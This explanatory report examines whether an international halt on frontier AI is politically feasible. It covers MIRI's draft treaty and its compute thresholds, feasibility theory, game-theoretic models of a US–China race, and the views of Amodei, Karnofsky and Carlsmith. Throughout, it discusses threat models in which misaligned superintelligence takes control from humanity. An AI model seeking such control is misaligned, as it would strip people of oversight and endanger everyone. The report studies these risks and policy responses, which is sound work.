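# Disputes over the political feasibility of an international halt on frontier AI

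## What a halt on frontier AI is and what "feasible" means

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and the work of building more capable ones. A number of researchers think this work, if it continues as it has, could lead to humans losing control of the world to machines or going extinct. Some of them want governments, especially those of the United States and China, to stop it by treaty. Others share much of the worry and differ mainly in their judgement of states. They expect that states will never sign such a treaty, or could not enforce it, so they put their effort elsewhere.

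Engineers build a modern AI system by running an automated process that adjusts hundreds of billions of numbers, called weights, until the system performs well. Nobody can tell from the weights how it will act in a situation unlike those in its training. Several companies nevertheless aim to build superintelligence, meaning AI substantially better than humans at all or nearly all mental work. The fear is that a system that capable, with goals its makers did not intend, might take control away from people for good. Researchers call the problem of giving AI the intended goals "alignment", and they disagree widely about how hard it is. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which 38% gave at least a one-in-ten chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as human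 extinction, if AI comes to outperform people at every task.

### Training, chips and the two countries

Training is the automated process that sets a model's weights, and it takes an enormous amount of arithmetic. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and the size of a training run is the total number of FLOP it uses. (Computer makers use a near-identical abbreviation for speed.) DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, or a four followed by twenty-four zeros. GPT-4 was the first model above 10^25, and by 2025 developers had trained about thirty such models, according to an estimate in MIRI's *Summary* of the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted. MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley where all the drafters work.

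Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run AI. Frontier AI relies on thousands of specialised chips wired together in data centres. A common reference point is Nvidia's H100, a chip with three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware. Sixteen H100s cost roughly $500,000 in 2025 and make up a cluster about the size of one at a well-funded university lab, which is far too small for frontier work. Very few firms can make such chips. Nvidia designs most of them, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them, and TSMC depends on machines that only the Dutch firm ASML produces. Proposals to control AI development tend to begin with hardware because a chip factory is much harder to copy than software. AI progress also depends on algorithms, since better ones get the same ability out of less compute.

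Most of the companies that can work at this scale are American or Chinese. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped and nobody else did, the next closest developer would probably need a couple of years. These figures are rough, and Scher and colleagues add that nobody knows how far today's frontier is from superintelligence. But they show why every serious proposal starts with the United States and China, and why a deal that included only those two would, by these estimates, halt frontier development only temporarily.

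### Halting, pacing and banning uses

A halt is an agreed stop to building more capable frontier AI until it can be done safely, with no fixed end date. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) describe a global moratorium on developing and deploying frontier systems until the field has "justified confidence that progress can resume without catastrophic risk", which they think could take decades of dedicated research. But the example treaty that Scher and colleagues published six months later (the "draft agreement") lets people keep using existing AI.

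Pacing means slowing frontier development by a limited amount without stopping it. The fullest worked example is *AI 2040*, a 2026 scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group directed by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. In it, the American and Chinese governments intervene, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Thomas Larsen, who presented the plan with Kokotajlo in Axios' *First look* (2026), spoke of spreading the development over "many, many years, maybe a decade or so". In the 80,000 Hours podcast episode *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo argued that output could still double every year during the slowdown. Pacing is hard to separate from a halt in practice, because rivals who agree to go slowly for a decade need much the same means of checking on each other as rivals who agree to stop.

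A ban on particular uses of AI differs from a halt on frontier AI. MIRI suggests, as an opening step, a joint American and Chinese promise not to use AI for cyber attacks on critical infrastructure. Both countries could fully keep that promise while training a larger system every month. The promise would be worth a good deal to someone mainly worried about what people do with AI, but it would do very little for someone mainly worried about the systems themselves.

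### The halt advocates and the research prescribers

Halt advocates are writers who present the case for AI risk and conclude by calling for an international halt. The best-known text is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, who argue that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would cause human extinction. Barnett and Scher's research agenda and the draft agreement provide the policy detail. All three come from MIRI, but others have made related proposals, including Anthony Aguirre in *Keep the Future Human* (2025).

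The other camp has no settled name. This report uses "research prescribers" for writers who make the case that AI is risky and then call for technical safety work, treating a halt as unlikely or secondary. Early examples of their work include Ajeya Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures* (2022) and *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, by Richard Ngo, Lawrence Chan and Sören Mindermann, which closes with a review of research directions. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), by the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, addresses politics more directly, sorting the options by how much political will they need. In this scheme, political will mainly determines how much time researchers get. Plan A has strong international cooperation and about ten years for safety work. Plan D has hardly any institutional support, and a small team inside a company does what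 it can with limited compute.

The camp that wants a halt and the camp that favors research rely on some of the same arguments about risk. Barnett and Scher, who want a halt, argue only briefly that loss of control is the default outcome. They refer readers to a short list of earlier work that includes Cotra's essay and the paper by Ngo and his co-authors. The agreement has limits, because anyone who relies on research has to think it might succeed in time, and Scher and colleagues doubt that it will. But someone who favors research could fully share that doubt and still decline to work for a treaty, because they think no treaty is coming.

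### Four questions inside one word

"Is a halt feasible?" combines four questions. Would states agree to one? Could they check that the others were complying? Could they enforce it against a member that cheated or a country that never joined? And would it last as long as it needed to?

People can be optimistic about one of these questions and pessimistic about another. Someone may think that chips are easy to count but that no American president would sign an agreement. Someone else may expect a bad enough accident to get both governments negotiating within weeks, but expect hidden data centres to wreck the deal within a few years. The questions also affect each other. A government that cannot check on its rival has less reason to agree to a halt, which is why Scher and colleagues, who assume that the United States and China will not trust each other, emphasise verification. A halt is also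 harder to maintain than to start, because as algorithms improve, inspectors have to find smaller amounts of hardware.

### Impossible, or only unlikely

Political philosophers often start from two tests of feasibility that fit this dispute well, both from Gilabert and Lawford-Smith's *Political Feasibility* (2012). The first is a yes-or-no test, which an outcome fails if a hard constraint, such as a law of logic or nature, rules it out. The second, which Hamlin quotes in full in *Feasibility Four Ways* (2017), is a matter of degree. One outcome is more feasible than another when the agent concerned would be more likely to bring it about, given that the agent tries. Soft constraints, such as economic systems, institutions and culture, lower the odds but can change.

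Lawford-Smith, in *Understanding Political Feasibility* (2013), writes the second test as a conditional probability:

$$SF(O) = P(O \mid \max A)$$

An outcome's degree of feasibility is its probability given that the agent takes the best action open to it. Because the definition assumes the agent takes that action, the agent's own reluctance does not make the outcome less feasible. If it did, anyone could escape an obligation by being unwilling to meet it. Southwood's *The feasibility issue* gives the example of Australia, which is virtually certain not to invade Tuvalu but could perfectly well do so.

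A halt passes the yes-or-no test, since no law of physics forces anyone to train a larger model, but that settles very little. How feasible a halt is depends heavily on who is acting, because on Lawford-Smith's account *other* people's motives count as constraints. In her example, Kim Jong-un could easily let people leave North Korea, so doing so is highly feasible for him. But it is not very feasible for Australia to take in North Korean immigrants, because Australia would need him to change his mind.

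Under the same test, the feasibility of a treaty to halt frontier AI depends on who is trying to bring it about. A campaign group in London has poor odds because both the American and Chinese governments are unwilling. For the White House, American reluctance is no longer an obstacle, though Chinese reluctance still is. If the two governments are treated as a single agent, the remaining obstacles are cheating, parties outside the treaty, and the technology.

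That last step is open to challenge. Lawford-Smith herself treats a collection of parties as an agent only if they have some way of deciding together. She says global carbon neutrality is possible and each country could take steps towards it, but she refuses to call it feasible because that would ignore the problem of getting everyone to act. Stemplowska (2016), in *Feasibility*, gives the example of everyone on Earth touching their nose next Tuesday. Nearly all would succeed if they tried, so judging feasibility by what would happen if everyone tried makes this highly feasible, which is absurd.

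The nose case does not show that a halt is infeasible, because two governments with embassies and a telephone line are much better placed to coordinate than billions of strangers. Stemplowska discusses a closer analogy from David Estlund. A patient needs one surgeon to cut and another to stitch, and cutting without stitching would only make his death worse. Each surgeon is going golfing whatever the other does, so neither has a reason to turn up. Stemplowska concludes that if the two cannot communicate, and each has good reason to expect the other to stay away, saving the patient is not feasible for them. Washington and Beijing can communicate, but they lack grounds for believing each other, which a treaty with inspections is meant to supply.

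Motives can also affect feasibility when someone cannot bring themselves to try. *Justice and Feasibility* (Gilabert 2017) gives the example of a man so afraid of spiders that he cannot decide to brush one off his friend, though doing so would be easy. A government locked in rivalry might be like that man, or it might merely be unwilling. Stemplowska's rule of thumb is to ask whether any conceivable incentive would move the agent. If one would, the agent is unwilling and the action still counts as feasible. Halt advocates believe they can name such an incentive. Scher and colleagues write that leaders who understood the risk of extinction would find the will to act. This is a claim about psychology and politics, and evidence could count against it.

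Some philosophers also use "infeasible" more loosely, for anything that nobody could achieve without undue sacrifice. Southwood objects, rightly it seems, that whether something requires too much sacrifice is a separate question from whether anyone can do it. Under the draft agreement, as its authors admit, the United States would give up its technological lead and everyone would lose some useful AI. A person who calls the agreement infeasible for those reasons probably means that it is not worth the sacrifice.

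### Feasible now, and feasible if leaders wanted it

Conditional feasibility is whether something could be done if leaders came to want it. Feasibility now, in the everyday sense, also depends on whether they want it or are likely to soon. An engineer reading the draft agreement might call it feasible because few factories make the chips and the data centres are large, while a diplomat might call it infeasible because of where the two governments currently stand. They could agree on all of these facts, since they are using "feasible" in different senses. Scher and colleagues hold both views. They believe that their treaty would be technically sufficient if states put it into force today, and they say that the political will to do so does not exist.

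Even once the two agree on terms, they may still disagree about whether governments' motives are likely to change, or whether it is worth preparing in case they do. Barnett and Scher propose building what they call an off switch, the technical and legal means to halt on demand, before anyone has decided to use it. This is sensible if governments might come to want a halt, but mostly wasted effort if they never do. The AI Futures Project makes a similar bet with its proposed slowdown, which it calls "a recommendation, not a prediction" but "plausible enough to aim for". Estimates of how likely policymakers are to adopt the plan can change even if the plan doesn't. In a later interview with Lawfare, an outlet on law and security, Kokotajlo discussed why he had already revised his.

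A claim of conditional feasibility can be true but of little use if the condition is remote enough. Gilabert warns against both "naive idealism", the pursuit of good outcomes with almost no chance of success, and "conservative realism", which treats as fixed what people could change. He offers no formula for telling which mistake one is making. A halt also raises a problem of timing. Scher and colleagues warn that more capable AI or new ways of building it could make their treaty less effective, so the condition might be met, with leaders wanting a halt, only after the means of verifying one had become much weaker.

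## The case that states could agree to a halt

Halt advocates argue that if leaders came to believe that a superintelligence built by anyone would kill them too, they would want to stop for selfish reasons. They rarely claim that any government is close to signing a treaty. Yudkowsky and Soares make this argument most fully in *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, an entry in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their short answer is that no nation would reject a ban if it understood the threat.

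### Belief, trust and the size of the risk

Yudkowsky and Soares start from the premise that nobody is close to making a superintelligence do what its operators want. The first country to build one would therefore gain nothing, because its people would die along with everyone else's. A leader who accepts this has no reason to race or to cheat on a treaty, and has good reason to help stop anyone who tries, even without any goodwill towards rivals. They point to North Korea, which flouted international law to build nuclear weapons but has never used them on its enemies, because its leaders understand that nobody wins a nuclear war.

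The North Korean example is weaker than it looks. North Korea wanted a bomb badly enough to put up with sanctions, but a government can own a bomb for decades without setting it off. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right about superintelligence, merely building it would be fatal. That difference would matter only to a leader who believed their claim, though, and a sceptical leader would doubt it.

Whether a country would defect also depends on how sure its leader is that AI would cause extinction. Yudkowsky and Soares think that people who expect defection imagine a leader who sees a 95% chance of wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone. They grant that a reckless state might take that risk. Scher and colleagues require much less conviction than the book does, and hold that even a 10% chance of extinction should be enough to make governments act.

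Some simple arithmetic shows how much turns on the number. Suppose a leader gives superintelligence a probability $p$ of killing everyone, values sole control of it at $W$, and counts extinction as a loss of $D$. If the rival has truly stopped, breaking the treaty looks worthwhile when

$$(1-p)W > pD$$

Almost any leader who put the risk of extinction at 95% would hold back. At 10%, a leader would hold back only if extinction seemed more than nine times as bad as winning seemed good, and at 5%, more than nineteen times. Many leaders would probably consider extinction that bad. But the calculation assumes that the rival has stopped. If the rival is still racing, a leader who puts the risk at 10% faces much of it either way, and might race to avoid coming second. Two governments could therefore both prefer a mutual halt but keep racing because neither trusts the other to stop.

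So belief is the only obstacle for leaders who are about as certain of catastrophe as Yudkowsky and Soares. For leaders who put the chance nearer 10%, trust is an obstacle too. Scher and colleagues cite two heads of frontier AI companies. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25%, and Elon Musk of xAI has indicated that he takes part because superintelligence would arrive without him anyway. Governments, unlike companies, can stop every firm on their territory at once and negotiate with each other, but these examples suggest that people can take the danger seriously and go on racing.

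The drafters propose inspections to address mistrust between states. In an August talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Aaron Scher (2025) compared a deal to the START treaties, which cut the American and Soviet nuclear arsenals. He wanted each side to be able to check that the other was following the rules.

Not every leader would have to be convinced of the danger. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine that the leaders of the United States, China, Russia, Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom are convinced, and say plainly that they will treat any attempt to build a superintelligence as a threat to their own lives. A leader elsewhere who disagreed would probably not want to defy them. If so, advocates of a halt would need to persuade only a handful of governments, above all those of the United States and China.

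Other halt advocates rely on a less drastic claim than human extinction. Lord Hunt, in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research* (2026), concedes that the major military powers have a clear incentive to seek a decisive advantage through superintelligence. But he argues that they could also lose control of their military systems, which increasingly contain AI, and that no nation has an interest in that. This argument may persuade officials who find human extinction far-fetched. But a general who worries about losing control of weapons could pay for better controls and keep building.

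### What the two governments would sign

Under Article I of the fifteen-article draft agreement, members promise not to build superintelligence or permit work that materially advances towards it, since nobody knows where the point of no return lies. Article II defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could test for that in advance, so the draft includes a presumption that anyone who develops AI beyond the limits without approval is trying to build a superintelligence.

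Article III puts the United States and China in charge as the first members of an Executive Council, which acts only when all its members agree. A Coalition Technical Body, led by a Director-General, does the daily work under the Council, subject to a veto by either country. The Director-General can change a threshold immediately if delay would be dangerous, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it.

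An earlier version on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* had a fifteen-member council that took most decisions by majority, with five seats for the permanent members of the UN Security Council. The two-member council is easier for the great powers to accept because no majority can outvote them. But challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to suspected sites, now also need consensus, so either power could block one on its own soil. Each would then depend heavily on its own intelligence services, whose work Article X explicitly protects.

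Articles IV and V contain the numbers:

| What the draft limits | Threshold | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Any training run | Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an already trained model | Above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |
| Training run of medium size | 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site, and may use only approved techniques |
| Small training run | Below 10^22 FLOP | Free |
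| Group of connected chips | Above 16 H100s or their equivalent | Must sit in a declared, monitored facility |

The thresholds complement each other. Sixteen H100s running at high utilization would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach the 10^24 ceiling. A university lab could therefore do small experiments on its own hardware, but a banned run on that hardware would take years. The ceiling is slightly below what developers used for models near the frontier in August 2025. Scher and colleagues would rather limit a system's capabilities than its training compute, but nobody can reliably predict those capabilities before training.

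The lower limit on further training is meant to address models that people already have. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models using more than 10^24 FLOP and had released the weights of many of them online. A treaty could not undo those releases, but it could ban the large-scale retraining that might make the models much more capable.

Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, each member would have to find its large chip clusters and bring them into declared facilities. Owners would keep their chips and could still run existing AI on them. Under Article VI, inspectors would track new chips from the factory onwards, and under Article VII, operators would have to switch off any chips whose use inspectors could not verify. Taiwan, the home of TSMC, poses a diplomatic problem because China would object to treating it as a state. The drafters suggest copying an arrangement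 under which Taiwan already accepts international nuclear inspections without being a party to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

Limits on hardware alone would still let people get more out of the same hardware, so Article VIII also restricts research. It covers research on better training methods for general-purpose AI, ways to spread a training run across multiple sites, and better design and manufacture of AI chips. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or self-driving cars, could continue. Article IX requires each member to set up a domestic agency to enforce these restrictions.

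Most of the remaining articles deal with suspicion and cheating. Article X offers asylum to whistleblowers, and Article XI gives an accused member five days to explain itself. Article XII permits sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or military strikes against a project to build superintelligence. Under Article XIII, the Technical Body could test newly trained models to check whether the thresholds were still low enough. Article XIV lets the Executive Council amend the whole agreement by itself. Other members may recommend changes but have no vote, which could make it hard to persuade countries such as France or India to join.

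### What would bring states in, and how a halt would end

Members could own AI chips and trade them with each other. The default would be to approve trades between members and refuse sales to outsiders. Membership would in effect be a licence to have AI hardware, and a country that stayed out and built up its own would risk a response under Article XII. Scher and colleagues also mention security benefits and access to shared AI infrastructure, with economic sanctions held in reserve. They expect that a coalition including both the United States and China could attract nearly every other state.

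That expectation is reasonable for countries that buy their chips abroad. The same inducements would do little for the United States, which already has the hardware, and not much more for China, whose chip industry is growing. Each of those two would instead get a halt by the other. Its leaders would value that halt according to how dangerous they think the technology is, so the inducements cannot replace the belief Yudkowsky and Soares hope to spread.

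The agreement would have no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might lift the restrictions once alignment researchers had a years-long record of success, experts agreed on which methods worked, and the world had strong controls on misuse. Development could then resume under global monitoring. Yudkowsky and Soares write that eighty years, roughly the time since the first atomic bomb, might well be enough. They do not think inspections could hold forever, so the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls for some other "off-ramp". One possibility it raises for solving alignment is making humans smarter.

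Under Article XV, a member that wants to leave early must give twelve months' notice and, during that time, hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its chipmaking equipment. After leaving, it could still face strikes under Article XII if it tried to build superintelligence. These terms could deter a small country from leaving, but they are less credible for the two superpowers, because if one of them left, only the other could force it to comply. The drafters mention a stronger mechanism, in which each superpower installs switches that let the other permanently shut down its chips, but they left it out in favour of what they call minimal deterrence.

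### What the drafters concede

Scher and colleagues concede that political will is missing and that a treaty would have drawbacks that matter to governments. Inspections could leak secrets, industry and financial markets would suffer, and a state that tracks researchers and centralises computing could turn those powers on its own citizens. They think the risk of authoritarian abuse is greater without a treaty, because a handful of people could end up controlling an aligned superintelligence. They describe their thresholds as best guesses. The draft treaty sets the line at sixteen chips, though they say clusters of under 100 may already be quite difficult to find.

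The most serious concession from Scher and colleagues is that they vouched for their scheme only under the conditions of November 2025. They estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of three each year. If that trend continues, a training run at the permitted maximum one year after publication would match a run that used three times as much computation at the time of publication. Nobody has yet lowered the threshold to compensate.

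A related worry is AI that can do AI research. The draft concentrates on training because Scher and colleagues judged that the systems of August 2025 could do little to speed up the field by themselves. Once systems can, inspectors would have to monitor what people use AI for as well as what they train, which Scher and colleagues expect to be far more intrusive. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, has since warned that forthcoming models could automate AI research, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. If they do, the drafters will need a different treaty.

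Since the will for a full agreement is missing, Scher and colleagues sketch a route that starts with less demanding steps. After an opening promise about cyber attacks, the two countries would exchange confidential annual reports on their most consequential systems and warn each other before large training runs. Then they would jointly test inspection methods and negotiate limits. Scher and colleagues call this one hypothetical path and do not recommend it over others. The earlier version on the book's website, however, advises against small steps that let research continue while keeping the option to stop, on the grounds that the situation is already out of hand and may not become clearer in time.

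### Starting with a ban at home

ControlAI, a campaigning nonprofit based in Britain, proposes a different route to an international halt. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* (September 2026), its founder, Andrea Miotti, calls for strong countries to ban superintelligence at home and then seek bilateral agreements with others. Western control over AI chips would provide a way to check on other countries, and credible deterrence would back the agreements. Miotti explicitly rejects a global regulator. He also rejects pacing, arguing that reaching superintelligence more slowly would not make it less dangerous.

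Miotti's plan requires less diplomacy at the start. Britain or the United States could legislate without waiting for China, whereas the draft agreement cannot begin until both the United States and China sign. Miotti's plan also offers China much less. Scher and colleagues give China a veto and its own inspectors, while Miotti would use Western leverage over the chip supply to verify compliance. A Chinese leader who feared superintelligence might accept either arrangement, but one who mainly feared American dominance would probably see Miotti's plan as confirming that fear.

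In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) urges governments to act now instead of waiting for "another warning shot". Miotti's evidence that politics can move quickly comes mostly from Britain. On 8 September 2026 the MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to ban superintelligence and require the government to champion an international agreement. A few days later more than 70 MPs and peers urged the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support such a law, as The Jakarta Post's *AI regulation is becoming a question of national security* (2026) also reports. However, Parliament has well over a thousand members, and Britain is not one of the two countries whose halt would matter most. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have announced a bill with similar aims.

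Critics have doubted ControlAI's reading of China before. *A Narrow Path*, the group's earlier plan, proposed a treaty covering the technical routes to misaligned superintelligence. *Local detours on a narrow path*, a critique written for a policy exercise organised by Apart Research, predicts that such a treaty would struggle in China because it rests on unrealistic assumptions about how a one-party state works. The criticism also applies to Yudkowsky and Soares, who write mostly about what leaders believe, because a convinced leader still has to get ministries, companies and the army to carry out the decision.

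### Whether the terms have to come first

In a Townhall column, *It Wouldn't Be Intelligent to Ban AI Superintelligence*, the American writer Sam Raus (2026) objects that superintelligence has no technical, scientific or legal definition. He argues that a ban on it would therefore stop AI models from improving at all, and that China would be unlikely to respect the rules anyway.

Raus's point is half right as an objection to the draft agreement. Inspectors would count FLOP and chips, so nobody would have to recognise a superintelligence to apply the draft. But the draft would stop general-purpose models from improving much, as intended. The point is a stronger objection to the position of Miotti, who wants to ban superintelligence while AI for defence and economic competition moves ahead. He describes superintelligence as swarms of autonomous systems that could outcompete humanity and that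 no human can control. A regulator could hardly apply that description to a training run before it began.

Public support for a prohibition is vague in the same way. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, released a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. Castanet's *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'* lists signatories as politically different as Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. Another signatory, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, wrote that the proposal was not a ban "or even a moratorium in the usual sense", because it only asked for adequate safety measures. People who agree on a thirty-word statement might well disagree about the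 terms of a fifteen-article treaty.

The fifteen articles also have gaps. Scher and colleagues leave the exact definition of an AI chip and the methods for monitoring a training run to unwritten annexes. A division of the Technical Body would decide later which research to forbid and which only to monitor. The drafters consider this normal because the Non-Proliferation Treaty also left the details of inspections to separate arrangements with each country. On the book's website, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* presents the text as a starting point for a time when leaders have "woken up", and warns that its authors are not policy experts and may have made foolish mistakes. MIRI adds that many policies lack political will until they suddenly gain it.

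On this view, negotiators can settle the terms once leaders want a deal. That seems right for the definition of a chip, but less so for terms that determine what a country gives up. For instance, the draft allows lighter inspection of military and intelligence data centres but leaves the Council members to work out how much foreigners would get to see. An American president could hardly judge whether a halt was in the national interest without knowing that. Yudkowsky and Soares report that members of both the House and the Senate have already asked them what concrete legislation would help.

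## The case that a halt cannot be counted on and research must do the work

People who prescribe research argue that nobody should plan on getting a halt, though few of them say a halt would be bad. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, makes this argument most strongly. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he rules out stopping AI development because others would go ahead regardless. He thinks democracies can gain some time by restricting chip exports, and should use it to build AI more carefully. By September he was also calling for the industry to coordinate on its pace. Holden Karnofsky and Joe Carlsmith, who both work at Anthropic and write in a personal capacity, are much more supportive of a halt but don't think anyone can rely on it.

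Earlier writers who prescribed research wrote little about whether an international halt is politically feasible. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann briefly discuss how companies and countries might agree not to race, but they do not discuss a halt. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, circulated in 2023 and published in 2024, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues call for much more spending on safety research and want governments to be ready to halt development in response to worrying capabilities. But they treat a halt as one of a regulator's powers and do not ask whether the United States and China would agree to stop together.

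### What Karnofsky and Carlsmith want, and what they expect

In 2023 Karnofsky was promoting responsible scaling policies, in which a company says what protections it needs before it builds more capable AI. In *We're not ready*, an essay he wrote as part of that campaign, he put the chance of a world run by misaligned AI, or something similar, at between 10 and 90% if developers built advanced AI soon and on their existing course. "If it were all up to me, the world would pause now," he wrote. His ideal pause, similar in scope to what Scher and colleagues later drafted, would cover general improvements in AI capabilities, the chips most useful for large training runs, and new algorithms. He thought it might have to last for decades, with short periods of development in between.

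Karnofsky didn't make campaigning for a halt a priority, partly because he feared a campaign would achieve only a partial one. If some countries paused, researchers might move to others. A ban on large training runs that didn't also restrict chips and algorithms could lead to a sudden jump in capabilities and a fiercer international race. Loosely enforced rules might drive out careful developers and leave only the less careful ones. Karnofsky guessed that an American law against training runs beyond the level of the best existing models would probably be good, even without international enforcement, as long as the public broadly supported it. He guessed that a pause by executive order would be bad if the next president was likely to cancel it. He had little confidence in either guess, but they suggest that the value of campaigning depends a lot on what happens if the campaign only partly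 succeeds.

Scaling policies were meant to appeal to people who would never support an immediate pause, such as those who thought the danger was distant or cared more about keeping America ahead. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic's first policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Anthropic dropped that commitment in the version it released in February 2026. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, takes much of the responsibility for the change. He says that it would be a mistake for Anthropic to slow down on its own, and that the world lacks broad political will to treat AI like nuclear power. He also says he wouldn't want Anthropic to press ahead with high-risk systems if an industry-wide pause looked like a real alternative.

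Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, expects that a wiser and better coordinated civilisation would hold back superintelligence for at least several years. He is impatient with people who accept that humanity might need to slow down to survive but refuse to consider doing so. In scenarios where slowing down is necessary, he writes, "our plan is to die." He is fairly hopeful that a government could restrain companies on its own territory, and his doubts are mostly about whether rival governments could restrain each other.

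### Money and military power

The most familiar reason for those doubts is that advanced AI is very valuable to whoever has it. Karnofsky says that some companies not far behind the frontier would see a rival's pause as an opportunity. Governments face a similar temptation because powerful AI might, in Carlsmith's view, bring lasting military dominance. A halt that covered hardware would also hurt large existing businesses. One reader replied to Karnofsky's 2023 essay that a pause of more than ten years would probably destroy Nvidia and seriously damage TSMC.

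In passages that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei says that government action can destroy economic value and coerce people who doubt the risks and may turn out to be right. He wants interventions to be as "surgical" as possible because he thinks demands for extreme action lead to backlash. Mowshowitz, who is more worried than Amodei, mostly agrees that interventions should be narrow, but he says Anthropic has used the same argument against bills that were already narrow, including SB 1047, a California AI safety bill.

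Amodei runs one of the companies that a halt would stop, Carlsmith and Karnofsky work for it, and Karnofsky is married to its president. These ties are a good reason to be careful with their judgement of what is possible, although they don't explain why Karnofsky would say he wanted a global pause.

The commercial argument is much stronger against one company pausing than against a treaty. Competitors can take Anthropic's customers if it pauses alone, but if every developer has to stop, only one that cheats can gain this way. So Karnofsky's case against unilateral pauses, which is most of what he argues in 2026, has fairly little bearing on whether the United States and China could stop together. On that question, he relies on a broader judgement about politics and on his view that the race is not really a coordination problem, because some participants want to race.

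### Distrust, and who gets to see the secrets

Carlsmith is less sure that the participants want to race. In his example of two rival countries, the chance of extinction is 50% if yours builds superintelligence first, 60% if the rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. If neither rushes and humanity survives, the resulting world order is somewhere between the ones you and your rival would have chosen.

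His figures imply a simple test. On a scale where extinction counts as 0 and a world led by your country counts as 1, let $m$ be the value of the in-between world. Rushing while the rival holds back is worth 0.5, and holding back together is worth $0.9m$. You should therefore hold back if

$$0.9\,m > 0.5, \quad \text{or } m > 0.56$$

A country would fail that test only if it disliked sharing the world quite strongly. But a country that expects its rival to rush should rush too, since it thinks it is slightly safer than the rival and would rather win. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only by working together but will each chase a hare if they expect the others to leave. It is easier to escape than a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Carlsmith warns that the comparison doesn't hold if one government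 doesn't believe in the risk, because that government may rush even if it knows the other has stopped.

He also describes a problem that would remain even if both governments decided to cooperate. Inside one country, a company can show a regulator evidence that its next system is safe, and the regulator can keep the company's methods secret from competitors. The United States and China have no regulator that both would trust to do this, and the country in the lead would risk the most by revealing its methods. If an international body had Chinese staff, American officials would assume that anything they showed it went straight to Beijing, where it could help a hidden project.

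A complete stop avoids some of this, because nobody has to approve the next system. But the draft agreement would have American and Chinese inspectors approve medium-sized training runs, and it expects development to resume eventually. Carlsmith thinks states are less likely to adopt a halt with no serious plan for approving safe systems, so putting off that plan could make the treaty harder to sign.

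Even so, he thinks a large coalition that monitored chips could be reasonably confident of preventing world-ending AI for at least a few years. He doubts it could do so for decades, mainly because better algorithms would reduce the hardware a cheater would need. He disagrees with the halt advocates much less than Amodei does, but the difference is important because the halt Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind could last eighty years. Carlsmith wants AI systems to do most of the safety research, and a few years might be plenty for that.

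### The time a treaty would take

Amodei thinks AI that is more capable than Nobel Prize winners in most relevant fields could be one or two years away, but it could also take much longer. Karnofsky reported in February 2026 that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that AI would cross two of the company's more serious danger thresholds within two years. Governments would have to negotiate a treaty and win a two-thirds vote for it in the US Senate, and setting up monitoring would take months more.

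Governments might also start late. Karnofsky describes a "grey zone" in which developers can no longer show that a system is safe but nobody can convincingly show that it is dangerous. His example is from Anthropic, where he works. In May 2025 the company introduced stronger protections against the use of its models to make chemical and biological weapons, because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after a good deal of work, including a randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. If politicians wait for that kind of evidence before negotiating, they could easily wait too long.

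The example is about people misusing AI, so it may be a poor guide to what evidence of AI escaping control would look like. If the short forecasts are right, there is also less time for research, as there is for treaties. Karnofsky himself wrote in 2023 that even decades might not be enough time to prepare. But people can start research without waiting for two governments to agree.

### Where one more person makes a difference

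Someone can accept all of this and still think that working for a halt is the best use of their time. Carlsmith says that what matters is "the expected value of marginal effort, not the overall probability of success." In symbols, the value of one person's work is roughly

$$\Delta p \times V$$

where $\Delta p$ is how much that person changes the probability of success and $V$ is how much success would be worth. The overall probability doesn't appear. Suppose a halt has a 5% chance of happening and safety research has a 30% chance of working. A talented campaigner who could raise the 5% to 5.1% should probably campaign if the alternative is to raise the 30% to 30.01%, assuming that success would be worth about the same either way.

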